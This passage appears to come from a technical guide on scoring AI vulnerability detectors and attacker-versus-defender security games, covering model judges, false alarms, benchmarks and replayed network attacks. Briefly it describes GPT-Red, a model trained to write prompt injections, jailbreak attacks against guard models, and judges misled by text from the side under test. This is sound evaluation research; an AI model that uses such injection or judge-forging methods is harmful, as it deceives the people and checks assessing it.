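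Even a root-cause match can be luck, because a detector may report the same flaw in any code of that kind. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested for this with 50 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. They gave each detector the vulnerable function and, separately, the patched version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its reasoning mode found 34 of the 50, a recall of 68 percent, but for eight of those 34 it reported the same vulnerability in the patched function. It therefore distinguished the vulnerable function from the patched one in only 26 of the 50 cases, or 52 percent. Liu and Böhme's own method, which used the same model to infer the developer's assumptions, found 39 and reported the same vulnerability in six of the patched versions.

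In a game, clean samples can replace the patched versions. A sensible minimum for a match is that the finding identifies the same resource and root cause as the label. The CWE number is better scored separately, because competent people also disagree about which one applies.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A fixed rule might accept a finding if its CWE number equals the one in the manifest and its line numbers overlap with those listed there. This rule takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time, and lets a reader see exactly why a finding failed. But it would reject finding B if the detector called it CWE-552 instead of CWE-732, although both labels are defensible. A language model can recognise that the two descriptions mean the same thing, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

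*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on the same outputs. It used Garak, a program that sends hostile prompts to a language model and decides, mostly with fixed rules, whether each attack worked. A model then judged about 23,000 responses a second time. The two judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of the responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. Replacing the fixed rules where the judges disagreed raised accuracy, measured mostly as agreement with a third model, from 72 to 89 percent. The choice of judge could move a reported score by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. Matching vulnerabilities is a different task, but Garak's rules fail because they look for particular words, and that problem applies here too.

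Direct evidence on model judges in security is mostly favourable, but the samples are small:

| Source | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Böhme | Whether a finding explains a known vulnerability | 48 of 50 |
| Conde and colleagues | Whether a finding matches an entry, is a duplicate or is false | About 49 of 50 |
| *GRID*, precision | Whether an extracted fact is correct | 154 of 191 (80.6%) |
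| *GRID*, recall | Whether a known fact was found | 171 of 187 (91.4%) |

With 48 correct out of 50, the true rate could be as low as about 86 percent. Conde and colleagues selected their 50 findings from a larger set and picked GPT 5.4 Mini as the judge because it did best on those same findings, so its accuracy on new findings may be lower. *GRID* (2026) is about extracting facts from security reports, a looser task than matching a finding to a manifest entry. Its results show that a judge can be much better at one kind of decision than at another.

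The two kinds of error therefore need separate measurements. Let m be the share of true matches that the judge rejects and a the share of non-matches that it accepts. If the true precision is p, then

measured precision = (1 − m) × p + a × (1 − p).

With m at 5 percent and a at 20 percent, a detector whose true precision is 70 percent scores 72.5 percent, which is nearly right, but one whose true precision is 30 percent scores 42.5 percent. A lenient judge raises the scores of bad detectors most, because more of their findings are wrong and could be accepted by mistake. An evaluator who has measured m and a on hand-checked examples can solve the formula for p.

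Liu and Böhme checked every match by hand, so false matches couldn't inflate their recall. The judge could still lower it by wrongly rejecting matches, because there were too many unmatched findings to check them all. They also used a judge from a different company than the detectors, since models tend to favour answers from their own family. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) found in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* that both fixed rules and model judges can go wrong when they rely on text written by the side under test. The judge in a game should therefore look at the code a finding cites, not only the detector's account of it.

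### Findings that match no entry

Suppose a larger game has 100 manifest entries, all of them real. The detector reports 100 distinct findings, and 70 of them match an entry. Precision and recall are both 0.70. The 30 unmatched findings are all false positives under the definition in *Key Concepts*.

An expert then reads the 30 findings and concludes that 15 describe real vulnerabilities that the manifest omits. This means 85 of the detector's 100 findings are real, so its precision is 0.85. The code now has 115 known vulnerabilities, and the detector found 85 of them, so its recall is 85/115, or 0.74.

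| | Manifest only | After reviewing unmatched findings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 70 | 85 |
| False alarms | 30 | 15 |
| Known vulnerabilities | 100 | 115 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The new precision is close to the true value, but the new recall is too high. The 15 extra vulnerabilities are in the total only because this detector found them, and any extra ones it missed are still unknown. If a second detector finds another 10 that the first one missed, the first detector's recall falls to 85/125, or 0.68.

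Corrections of this size do occur. Liu and Böhme inspected the first finding their method gave for each of the 50 functions. Only 23 matched the known vulnerability, a precision of 0.46 against the answer key. Another 14 were real vulnerabilities missing from the answer key, and developers had already patched 11 of them. Counting all 14 as correct raised the precision to 0.74. Ten of the 13 remaining errors came from analyzing each function without the rest of the program, where another function prevented the problem.

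One detector can't complete an answer key, because different models find different issues. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

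Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review unmatched findings, add the real ones to the answer key, and rescore every detector automatically. A fair ranking requires this rescoring. If the evaluator reviews only one detector's unmatched findings, only that detector gains precision. Reviewers also shouldn't know which detector reported a finding.

It takes less work to leave unlisted vulnerabilities out of the false-positive count. When a model reports a different, unknown vulnerability in patched code, *From SFT to RL* counts the answer as correct. This avoids penalizing a detector for finding a real but unlisted vulnerability, but it also lets the detector invent vulnerabilities without penalty. The false-alarm rate then counts only reports of the vulnerability that was patched.

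Liu and Böhme measure how much reading a detector creates for reviewers by dividing its number of findings by the number of known vulnerabilities it found. They call this ratio overhead. Their method gave 310 findings for 39 vulnerabilities, an overhead of 7.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in reasoning mode had an overhead of 11.3. VulTrial, in which several agents debate each finding before reporting it, had an overhead of 3.3, but its recall was 42 percent. Some findings that match no known vulnerability may still be real, so overhead is an upper limit on wasted effort, but it doesn't present unreviewed findings as proven mistakes.

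### Clean samples and rare vulnerabilities

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses a test set of only vulnerable functions and acknowledges that precision is therefore 1.0 under all conditions and accuracy equals recall. A program that called every function vulnerable would get a perfect score.

Suppose an evaluator adds one clean file for each vulnerable one, and a detector flags 80 percent of the vulnerable files and 24 percent of the clean ones. The detector classifies 80 percent of the vulnerable files and 76 percent of the clean files correctly, so its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 78 percent. On this even mix, 80 of every 104 flagged files are vulnerable, so its precision is 77 percent.

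A real codebase has far fewer vulnerable files. If the detector searches 10,000 files and 1 percent are vulnerable, the result looks like this:

| | Vulnerable files | Clean files |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 100 | 9,900 |
| Files the detector flags | 80 | 2,376 |

Only 80 of the detector's 2,456 alarms are true, a precision of about 3 percent. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.78, but its precision fell because there are 99 clean files for every vulnerable one.

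In general, if a share v of the files is vulnerable, r is the share of vulnerable files that the detector flags, and f is the share of clean files that it flags, then

share of alarms that are true = r × v / (r × v + f × (1 − v)).

For half of the alarms to be true at v = 1 percent and r = 80 percent, f would have to fall from 24 percent to about 0.8 percent. A detector that raises no alarms on 100 clean files could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.8 percent would take about 370 clean files with no alarms.

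An evaluator should therefore report r and f, so that readers can put in the value of v for their own code, because precision from a game applies only to code with the game's mix of vulnerable and clean files. These figures count whole files, so a detector that flags a vulnerable file for the wrong reason still gets credit. The evaluator needs the matching described above to identify those cases.

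### How certain a score is

If a detector finds 70 of 100 vulnerabilities and the results are independent, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Results from the same file are rarely independent, though, because a detector that misreads the file may miss every vulnerability in it.

The formula that Kohli used for judges with correlated errors also works here. The evaluator divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is now the number of vulnerabilities per file and ρ is the correlation between results in the same file. Suppose the 100 vulnerabilities are in 20 files, five to a file, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the 100 results carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 16 points.

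An evaluator can calculate the margin of error without knowing ρ by using a method called the bootstrap. A program draws 20 files at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculates recall on that selection. It repeats this several thousand times, and the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results is the margin of error. The program has to draw whole files, because drawing single vulnerabilities would again treat them as independent. If several files come from one game or one host project, it should draw whole games or projects. To compare two detectors, it should calculate the difference between their recall on each selection, since both are tested on the same easy and hard files.

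Conde and colleagues tested their agents on 108 vulnerabilities from only three applications, which had 60, 28 and 20. A bootstrap over three applications gives very little information about how the agents would do on a fourth.

The averaging method can also change the result. Suppose a detector finds three of nine vulnerabilities in one file and the only vulnerability in another. Pooled recall is 4/10, or 40 percent, while the average recall across the two files is 67 percent. Pooling gives more weight to files with many vulnerabilities. Either method is defensible if the evaluator chooses it in advance and reports it.

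Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so one run isn't enough. Conde and colleagues ran each agent three times and reported the average and spread. To compare two agents, they recommend using Welch's t-test, which assesses whether a difference could be due to chance, and reporting the size of the difference relative to the variation between runs. They warn that with so few runs, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. More runs reduce the noise from the model, but they don't make up for too few files.

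Combining the findings of several runs measures what a user gets by repeating the search. The agent program Strix nearly doubled its recall over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and remained fairly precise. Another program, PentAGI, lost much of its precision with the same model because its false alarms accumulated. Evaluators who publish combined recall should also publish combined precision.

### Amazon's Deception Benchmark

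The largest recent test of false alarms is the Deception Benchmark from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It tests whether models can distinguish real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky (Pogorelec, *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, 14 September 2026). The benchmark contains 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages and covers more than 70 CWE categories. AWS scores 9,695 of the samples and mixes in the other 5,127 so that developers can't tell which ones count.

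AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes two kinds of scored sample. In 6,988 code-level samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small fix, and both look suspicious. For example, both versions of a web page may use a visitor's input in a database query, but the safe one passes the input separately so the database can't run it as a command. The other 2,707 samples place the same code in different surroundings. For example, the code might let an attacker make a server send requests to private machines unless a network rule blocks them, so the detector has to account for the rule.

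Models wrote the Deception Benchmark's samples in a loop that made the samples harder whenever the leading models classified them easily, and this selection also affects what the scores mean. The benchmark measures whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms. The paired test that Liu and Böhme borrowed from PrimeVul serves much the same purpose, as do the traps in Pellew and Raza's RealVuln, so AWS overstates when it calls its benchmark the first to measure this. But the Deception Benchmark is much larger than either.

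AWS checked the labels by repeated blind review. Several reviewers examined each label without seeing one another's opinions or the reasoning behind it. If they disagreed, an adjudicator compared that reasoning with the objection, and people decided any cases still unresolved. AWS repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3 percent of the scored samples. It moved samples with disputed labels to the unscored group and never changed the labels.

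This rule keeps mistaken corrections out of the answer key, and a game's designers could adopt it for disputed manifest entries. Its drawback is that the samples that divide reviewers often need the most careful judgement. It also can't catch a wrong label that every reviewer accepts.

People then reviewed 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no label errors. This is good evidence that the labels are accurate, but the true error rate could still be up to about 3 percent. If all those errors were in the half labeled safe, about 6 percent of that half would actually be vulnerable. Errors at that rate couldn't explain most of the false alarms in the results, but they would matter for a model close to AWS's target of less than 10 percent for both kinds of error.

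AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. The direct prompt requires a verdict. The proof-of-exploit prompt requires the model to show how to exploit any vulnerability it reports. In this table, false alarms are the share of safe samples that a model labeled vulnerable, and misses are the share of vulnerable samples that it labeled safe.

| Model | False alarms, direct | Misses, direct | False alarms, proof of exploit | Misses, proof of exploit |
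|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
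| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, most models called nearly everything vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all of the vulnerable code and 99 percent of the safe code, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Precision ranged from 52 to 71 percent on a test where slightly more than half the samples are vulnerable. AWS writes that the models catch "up to 95 percent" of real vulnerabilities with this prompt, but its own table shows that they all caught about 95 percent or more.

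The proof-of-exploit prompt reduced the false-alarm rate by 17 to 74 percentage points but raised the miss rate. No model got both rates below 10 percent with either prompt. GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate came within a tenth of a point of that threshold, a gap too small to be meaningful with roughly 4,700 safe samples, but the model missed a third of the vulnerabilities.

The prompt also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-lowest accuracy with the direct prompt, 53.8 percent, but one of the highest with the proof-of-exploit prompt, 75.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with the proof-of-exploit prompt at 58.9 percent, while the much older Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.2 percent. Claude Opus 5 came first with both prompts, at 77.3 and 79.3 percent. Results from a single prompt may therefore reflect how each model reacts to that prompt more than how well it understands the code.

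These false-alarm rates don't apply to ordinary software, because every safe sample in the benchmark resembles a vulnerable one. Most files in a real project don't look suspicious, so a model should flag far fewer of them. The rates are more relevant to triage, where another tool has already picked out suspicious code and the model has to sort the true warnings from the false ones.

The benchmark also scores only the verdict. Unlike root-cause matching, it gives full credit to a model that calls a sample vulnerable for the wrong reason.

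AWS cautions that it tested general-purpose models in a single pass without tools, not systems that take several steps, look things up or test their own conclusions. It doubts that repetition alone would help, because a successful attack proves that code is vulnerable but nothing comparable proves that code is safe. This argument is fair for asking the same model again, but weaker for an agent that can read a safeguard's documentation or send a test request through the network rule, because that agent gets information the model didn't have in a single pass.

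By early December 2026, there seemed to be no results for models newer than those in the table. This matters because the models were changing quickly. For example, with the direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 95.7 percent of the safe samples and Claude Opus 5 flagged 41.5 percent.

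## Taking labels from attacks on running systems

A manifest lists the vulnerabilities the generator tried to plant, so someone has to check every entry. In another kind of game, the red team attacks a running system, and a record of its actions is the ground truth. The blue team reads the system's logs and tries to reconstruct the attack. Its score measures how well it notices an intrusion, which is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities in code, but many of the same labelling problems come up.

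Attackers' own accounts are a poor substitute for such a record. In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) had 12 human teams break into a test network while trying not to set off its alarms. They put no logging software on the attackers' machines, so they took the ground truth from the teams' written reports and checked it by hand against the network's data. They then compared the attacks with the techniques listed in a public advisory on the hacking group Volt Typhoon. The teams had used all 28 techniques that applied to this network, but their reports covered only 19. The other nine appeared only in forensic traces, so an answer key based on the reports alone would have missed about a third of these techniques.

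### How Ares builds its answer key

*Ares*, from the security company Dreadnode, is an open-source system in which language models play both attacker and defender. Dreadnode's Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen presented it at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026. The game takes place in a modified version of Game of Active Directory, a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions.

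On the red team, a coordinating model gives seven specialist agents tasks such as scanning the network, stealing credentials and moving between machines. The coordinator picks each step after seeing the results of the last one. Two attacks rarely take the same path, so a checklist written in advance would soon stop matching what happened.

Fixed programs read the raw output of the attack tools and save confirmed discoveries, such as a working password, in a shared database. If an agent claims to control a domain (a group of accounts and machines under one administration) but nothing in the database supports this, the system ignores the claim. When the attack ends, Ares automatically turns the saved record and the state of the network, but not the agents' claims, into the criteria for scoring the blue team.

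This removes the most obvious source of phantom entries, but the record can still be wrong. Ares lets an operator add a password or a host by hand when an attack gets stuck. The red team never stole that password, so the logs contain no theft for the blue team to find. An organiser should leave such attacks out of the test or mark the added items. The key may also omit a real action if the programs don't recognise some tool's output. A defender that reports that action could lose points, just as a detector does for reporting an unlisted vulnerability.

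The blue team has a coordinator and four specialists. It sees only logs, performance data and alerts, and it suggests repairs without making them. Dreadnode divides an investigation into four stages: assessing the alert, finding the cause, tracing the attacker's movement between machines, and writing the report. The first stage allows 8 to 12 queries and the last two allow 20 each.

Both teams keep their working data in Redis databases. Before trusting a score, an organiser should check that the blue team's agents can't read the red team's records, which would reveal the answers just as a manifest left next to the code would.

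### The three-part score

The first part of the score covers indicators and techniques. An indicator is a trace such as an attacker's address or a malicious file, and the techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The second part, evidence quality, depends on how complete the evidence is and how well it ties each finding to actual events. It also rewards conclusions about the attacker's methods over details the attacker can easily change, such as a file's digital fingerprint. The third part, completeness, mainly means getting the timeline right, from the first compromise to the spread through the network.

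A demonstration at Black Hat shows why a single detection rate isn't enough. The red team performed 175 actions in 34 minutes, and the screen showed 47 detections and a detection rate of 91 percent. At that rate, the 47 detections covered about 159 actions, or more than three each on average. Matching one detection to several actions makes sense if one alarm describes a burst of related activity, but it is a looser rule than the one-to-one pairing used for vulnerabilities.

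The red team obtained four credentials in that attack. It read three of them from an account's description field, a script on a shared drive and a stored login setting. The blue team saw activity connected with two of these but classified it as file access and the start of a service. The red team got the fourth by requesting an encrypted login ticket and cracking it on its own machine, and the blue team caught the request. The blue team detected three of the four thefts, or 75 percent, if any related activity counts as a detection, but only one if it also has to recognise the theft.

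### Replaying an attack

Suppose one defender finds 8 of 10 actions in a noisy attack and another finds 5 of 10 in a quiet one. The first may be better, or it may have had the easier attack. The same problem arises when a developer changes a defender and its score goes up in the next live game.

Ares solves this by replaying recorded attacks. It saves the red team's record and the state of the network, then sets up a substitute environment and feeds the logs into it at their original speed. Every defender can then investigate the same events under the same time pressure. Replays also take far fewer resources than running the whole network again. If the organiser corrects a mistake in the answer key, they can rescore old investigations.

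*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) also uses fixed recordings. Agents receive Windows logs based on recordings of 106 real attack procedures and must report the exact times of the malicious events.

A defender can behave differently each time it faces the same replay, so each defender still needs several runs. Its memory also has to be reset between runs. Ares keeps a history of past investigations, including which queries worked, and a defender could use this history to do better on a recording it has already seen.

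Recorded attacks also don't change in response to what the defender does. This matters little for Ares, whose blue team only investigates, but it would matter for a defender that blocks accounts or disconnects machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took about 48 hours over five sessions to gain full control of one test network. When a live defender was present, it won. In one live run, the defender detected the attacker in 32 minutes and contained it in 48 minutes. A replay could measure the detection time but not the containment time, because the recorded attack would continue whatever the defender did.

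Another risk is that a defender learns to recognize one recording of an attack and misses other attacks of the same kind. NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike tested this with detection rules written by models. They kept the rules that matched a recorded attack and ran them against eight new attacks of the same kind. Five of the 11 rules (45 percent) from a system based on NVIDIA's own models detected at least one new attack, as did 10 of the 35 rules (29 percent) from a system based on a leading proprietary model. The other 31 rules, about two thirds of the total, detected none. With so few rules, the difference between the two systems could easily be chance.

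### Six rounds of self-improvement

Dreadnode used replays to let its blue team improve itself. After each set of investigations, the blue team saw its score, looked for the causes of its mistakes, and rewrote its own instructions and the code of its tools. Grace and Wendiggensen reported these results after six rounds. The blue team didn't use the held-out attacks to improve itself.

| | Training attacks, before | Training attacks, after | Held-out attacks, before | Held-out attacks, after |
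|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 55% | 75% | 54% | 72% |
| Timeline accuracy | 17% | 72% | 20% | 68% |
| Techniques covered | 42% | 58% | 25% | 62% |
| Indicators detected | 65% | 73% | 45% | 65% |

The gains on held-out attacks are good evidence that the blue team did more than memorise its training recordings. Grace and Wendiggensen said these attacks looked substantially different from the others. But they took place in the same family of practice networks, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the blue team would do on a company's own network.

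The overall score is harder to interpret because, on held-out attacks, it was higher than all three of the other figures, both before and after. If it is a weighted average, another component, most likely evidence quality, must have raised it. At the start, a blue team that scored 20 percent on the timeline and covered 25 percent of the techniques still had an overall score of 54 percent. Judging whether a defender is good enough therefore requires looking at the separate parts.

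Early versions of the blue team failed because two or three broad log queries could return 200,000 tokens, more than the model could handle, and because the blue team sometimes stopped after finding one compromised account. During the six rounds, it rewrote the program that extracts information from Windows logs eight times. It also began to predict the attacker's next move, which Dreadnode credits for the jump in timeline accuracy. Replaying the same attacks with only the predictions removed would test this explanation. The average cost of an investigation fell by about a quarter, from around $2.13.

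Dreadnode estimates that its network can produce about 240,000 different attacks, a figure it gets by multiplying roughly 300 routes by 20 variations in the agent's choices, 5 kinds of failure and 8 ways of branching out. Many of these attacks must be very similar, so an evaluator would learn much less from 1,000 of them than from 1,000 attacks on unrelated networks.

The network's weaknesses are also public, and a model's training data may include a guide to them. Dreadnode's *DreadGOAD*, the software that builds the network, can generate copies with different names for machines and accounts. Renaming stops a model from reusing remembered names, but the copies keep every attack path, so the model could still recognise a familiar sequence of steps.

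### Actions that leave no trace

When the red team cracked the login ticket on its own machine, the network logged nothing. If the answer key includes actions like this, even a perfect defender may not be able to reach 100 percent recall.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, measured this ceiling. They reconstructed attacks from published reports, generated matching logs, and defined what evidence would establish each action. One log entry is often not enough. For example, the record of a new file may identify the program that created it only by a number, and a second record is needed to link that number to the program's name. In their main test, which used ten attacks, the share of actions that the logs could establish depended heavily on which logs were available:

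| Logs available | Actions that the logs can establish |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| Only from individual computers | 85.3% |
| Only from network traffic | 37.3% |

If a defender with only network logs finds 30 percent of the attacker's actions, it has found about 80 percent of what it could have found. An organiser should report both figures. A company can use the first to see how much of an attack would go unnoticed with those logs, and the second is fairer for judging the model.

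Averaged over eleven models, agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3 percent of the actions that the logs could establish, but cited sufficient evidence in their reports for only 25.0 percent. A score based only on the final report would not show that agents had retrieved some of the evidence they failed to cite.

Similar totals can also come from different sets of documented actions. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs, the share of actions with sufficient citations fell only from 27.5 to 25.9 percent, among actions that could be established with or without those logs. Yet 35.5 percent of the actions that agents had sufficiently cited with full logs no longer had sufficient citations. Some of this change may be ordinary variation between runs.

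The organiser also has to decide when an investigation ends. In the Ares demonstration, detections were still arriving after the attack was over, so an early cut-off would have lowered recall.

### Ordinary activity

As with code, precision depends on how much harmless material the defender has to search. If almost everything in a test network's logs comes from the attack, a defender can report nearly anything suspicious and be right.

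In the full *APTInvestBench* collection, attack records make up less than 0.07 percent of the logs. *Secops-es-benchmark* puts five real intrusions into logs from a production system, so that defenders lose points for raising too many alarms. But production logs may already contain an intrusion nobody has noticed, which causes the same problem as an unlisted vulnerability.

NVIDIA acknowledges that its test had too little harmless traffic to show how many false alarms its rules would raise in normal use. Kern and colleagues also had minimal user activity, yet the open-source detection tools still had false-positive rates above 90 percent. An organiser should replay some periods of ordinary activity with no attack, which serve the same purpose as clean samples of code.

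### Judging a repair by attacking again

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a game that alternates attack and repair. The red team breaks into a web application and writes a report, the blue team changes the code, and the red team attacks the changed version. Success depends on whether the attack still works.

The experiment used ten known vulnerabilities in one application, a pharmacy management system written in PHP. Gemini 3 Flash played both teams for up to five rounds. The red team had up to 30 steps per attack, and the blue team could retry a failed repair three times. After each repair, the evaluation system restarted the application and checked that it still worked.

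This last check matters because deleting a vulnerable page also stops the attack. Huang and colleagues therefore record two results for each vulnerability:

| | Application still works | Application is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Successful defence | Service disruption |
| Attack succeeds | Failed defence | Failed defence |

The rate of successful defence reached 80 percent in the third round and 90 percent in the fifth, with no service disruption. In the comparison system, where agents cooperated without an opposing red team, the disruption rate reached 60 percent, so at that point it can have successfully defended against at most 40 percent of the vulnerabilities. The game also used 18 percent fewer tokens. But the test covered only ten cases in one application, so 90 percent means nine repairs, and the true rate could be as low as about 56 percent.

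*RvB* can distinguish a defender that repairs a faulty page from one that deletes it, which a detection score can't do because both defenders found the same vulnerability. But *RvB* doesn't measure detection, since the red team's report gives the blue team the vulnerable file, the faulty code and the cause.

A failed attack is also weak evidence of a good repair, because the red team may not have found a way in. The number of distinct successful exploits rose from five to seven during the game. If each used a different one of the ten vulnerabilities, at least three were never exploited, and at least two of those were among the nine counted as defended. By the same reasoning, a blue team that changed nothing could have scored 50 percent when the red team had only five exploits. To rule this out, an organiser needs a working exploit for each vulnerability in the original application, and should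 run it again after the repair. A new attack can then show whether the blue team fixed the underlying fault or only blocked one way of reaching it.

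## Measuring how hard the vulnerabilities were to find

A detector may find 90 percent of the planted vulnerabilities because it is excellent or because the generator planted easy ones. The evasion rate, which *Key Concepts* describes as the red team's "success at hiding", also depends on how well the blue team searches. An evaluator therefore needs results from several pairs of players to say much about either player.

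### Why two detectors can change places

Suppose two detectors search code from two generators. The table gives the share of vulnerabilities that each detector misses.

| | Generator A | Generator B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Detector Y | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Average | 20% | 35% | |

An evaluator using only generator A would put X ahead by 20 points, and one using only B would put Y ahead by 30. The ranking of the generators also depends on the opponent, since B looks much stronger against X while A looks stronger against Y.

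Y is ahead on average across both generators, but only because each generator supplied half of the vulnerabilities. If more than 60 percent came from A, X would be ahead. The right mix depends on which vulnerabilities the detector will encounter in use. It also helps to find out why the order changes. Perhaps A mostly plants missing settings and B mostly plants authorisation flaws. If so, recall by type is more useful to a buyer than recall by generator.

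A reversal can also be due to chance. With 100 independent vulnerabilities per generator, X's 20-point lead on A's code has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably real. With only 20 vulnerabilities, the margin is about 24 points, which is larger than the lead.

In a real example from Pahwa and colleagues, the same attacker scored very differently against two guards. Besides code, they tested their method on jailbreaks, which are requests reworded so that a model answers something it should refuse, and used a guard model to screen the requests. The final attacker succeeded on 27.8 percent of its attempts against WildGuard, a published guard, but on 9.3 percent against the guard that had trained alongside the attacker.

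### Testing every pair on the same samples

The direct remedy is to run every detector against every generator. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue that scores are hard to trust when people build and test attackers and defenders in isolation. Their platform can run any red-team program against any blue-team program on a shared target model. *Adversarial Arena* describes a competition that matched attackers and defenders from ten university teams over several rounds and ranked each side. Both projects concern attacks on language models, but the same design works for planted vulnerabilities.

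Running every detector on every sample is also manageable. If six generators each produce 50 samples, six detectors need 1,800 searches to cover all 300, but each sample needs to be generated and checked only once.

Each detector should search the same samples. If the generator writes new ones for each detector, one detector may get an easier set. Pahwa and colleagues trained a detector that reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent on code from an outside generator it had never trained against. A detector with ordinary supervised training scored 59.3 percent, but on different code, so they don't interpret the three-point gap.

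Shared samples also make the comparison more precise. Suppose X and Y both search the same 200 vulnerabilities. X finds 20 that Y misses, and Y finds 8 that X misses, so X's recall is six points higher, with a margin of error of about five points. If each searched its own set of 200 and their recall was near 70 percent, the margin would be about nine points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

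### Fitting ratings to the table

With many players, a rating for each one is easier to read than a large table. A common model gives generator i a strength g and detector j a strength d, and assumes that

log(e / (1 − e)) = g − d,

where e is the chance that a vulnerability from i escapes j. A program chooses the strengths that best fit all the results together. The method works even if some pairs never met, which is useful when a new detector joins.

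But a single rating can't represent a reversal. If we fit the rating model to the table of X and Y, with equal numbers of vulnerabilities in each cell, it predicts that X misses 22 percent of A's vulnerabilities and 38 percent of B's, and that Y misses 18 percent and 32 percent. It therefore ranks Y ahead against both generators, although X actually missed only 10 percent of A's. Evaluators should publish the table beside the ratings and point out the cells where the two disagree.

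Elo ratings, which come from chess, use a similar model but change after every game, which suits players whose skill changes over time. For detectors that stay the same, fitting all the games at once is better because their order then doesn't affect the ratings.

Pahwa and colleagues compared generators and detectors saved at different points in training, with 120 valid attempts for each pair. On average, late detectors missed 5 percent of the vulnerabilities from early generators, while early detectors missed 38 percent of those from late generators. A single strength rating for each generator and detector explains most of this pattern. The remaining variation was six times what chance would produce, which suggests that some generators or detectors were unusually good against particular opponents. They treat this as a description, not a formal test, because miss rates close to zero can produce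 some of the same variation.

### Measuring difficulty with outside detectors

An evaluator can also measure each vulnerability's difficulty separately, as the share of a reference panel of detectors that misses it. The panel should exclude the detectors being compared. Suppose the panel's detectors find, on average, 90 percent of A's vulnerabilities and 45 percent of B's. A detector that finds 80 percent of A's vulnerabilities is then worse than the panel average, while one that finds 60 percent of B's is better.

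When there are too few detectors to set some aside, the evaluator can split them into halves and use each half to measure difficulty when scoring the other. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) uses this method on general language-model benchmarks. The result still depends on which detectors are included. If they all come from one developer, it will reflect how hard a vulnerability is for that developer's models.

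Samples that nearly everyone finds or nearly everyone misses are of little use for ranking. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested attacks on AI agents in 21 scenarios where the attacker could see the defender's replies and adapt. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, between 0 and 1 percent of attacks succeeded, which is too low to separate a good defender from a mediocre one.

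### Prompted, querying and trained generators

A generator that only follows a prompt gets no feedback on whether the detector finds its vulnerabilities. If it can query the detector, it can test a draft and revise it based on the result. Training changes the model itself, so that it plants vulnerabilities that are harder to find even before its first query.

The best comparison of these three set-ups comes from a different task. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to write prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a web page, email or file to mislead a model that reads it. In one set of scenarios, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and better when it could test its attacks on the defender. GPT-Red, a copy of GPT-5.5 trained further against many defenders, succeeded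 in far more scenarios.

GPT-Red also tended to make more queries, but it still did better than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number. The gap was largest on hard tasks. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models progressed similarly through the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A prompted generator may therefore look adequate until an evaluator needs samples that the best detectors miss.

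Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker did better when it revised one attack over several queries than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. An evaluator should therefore report how many queries the generator had and what it saw after each one.

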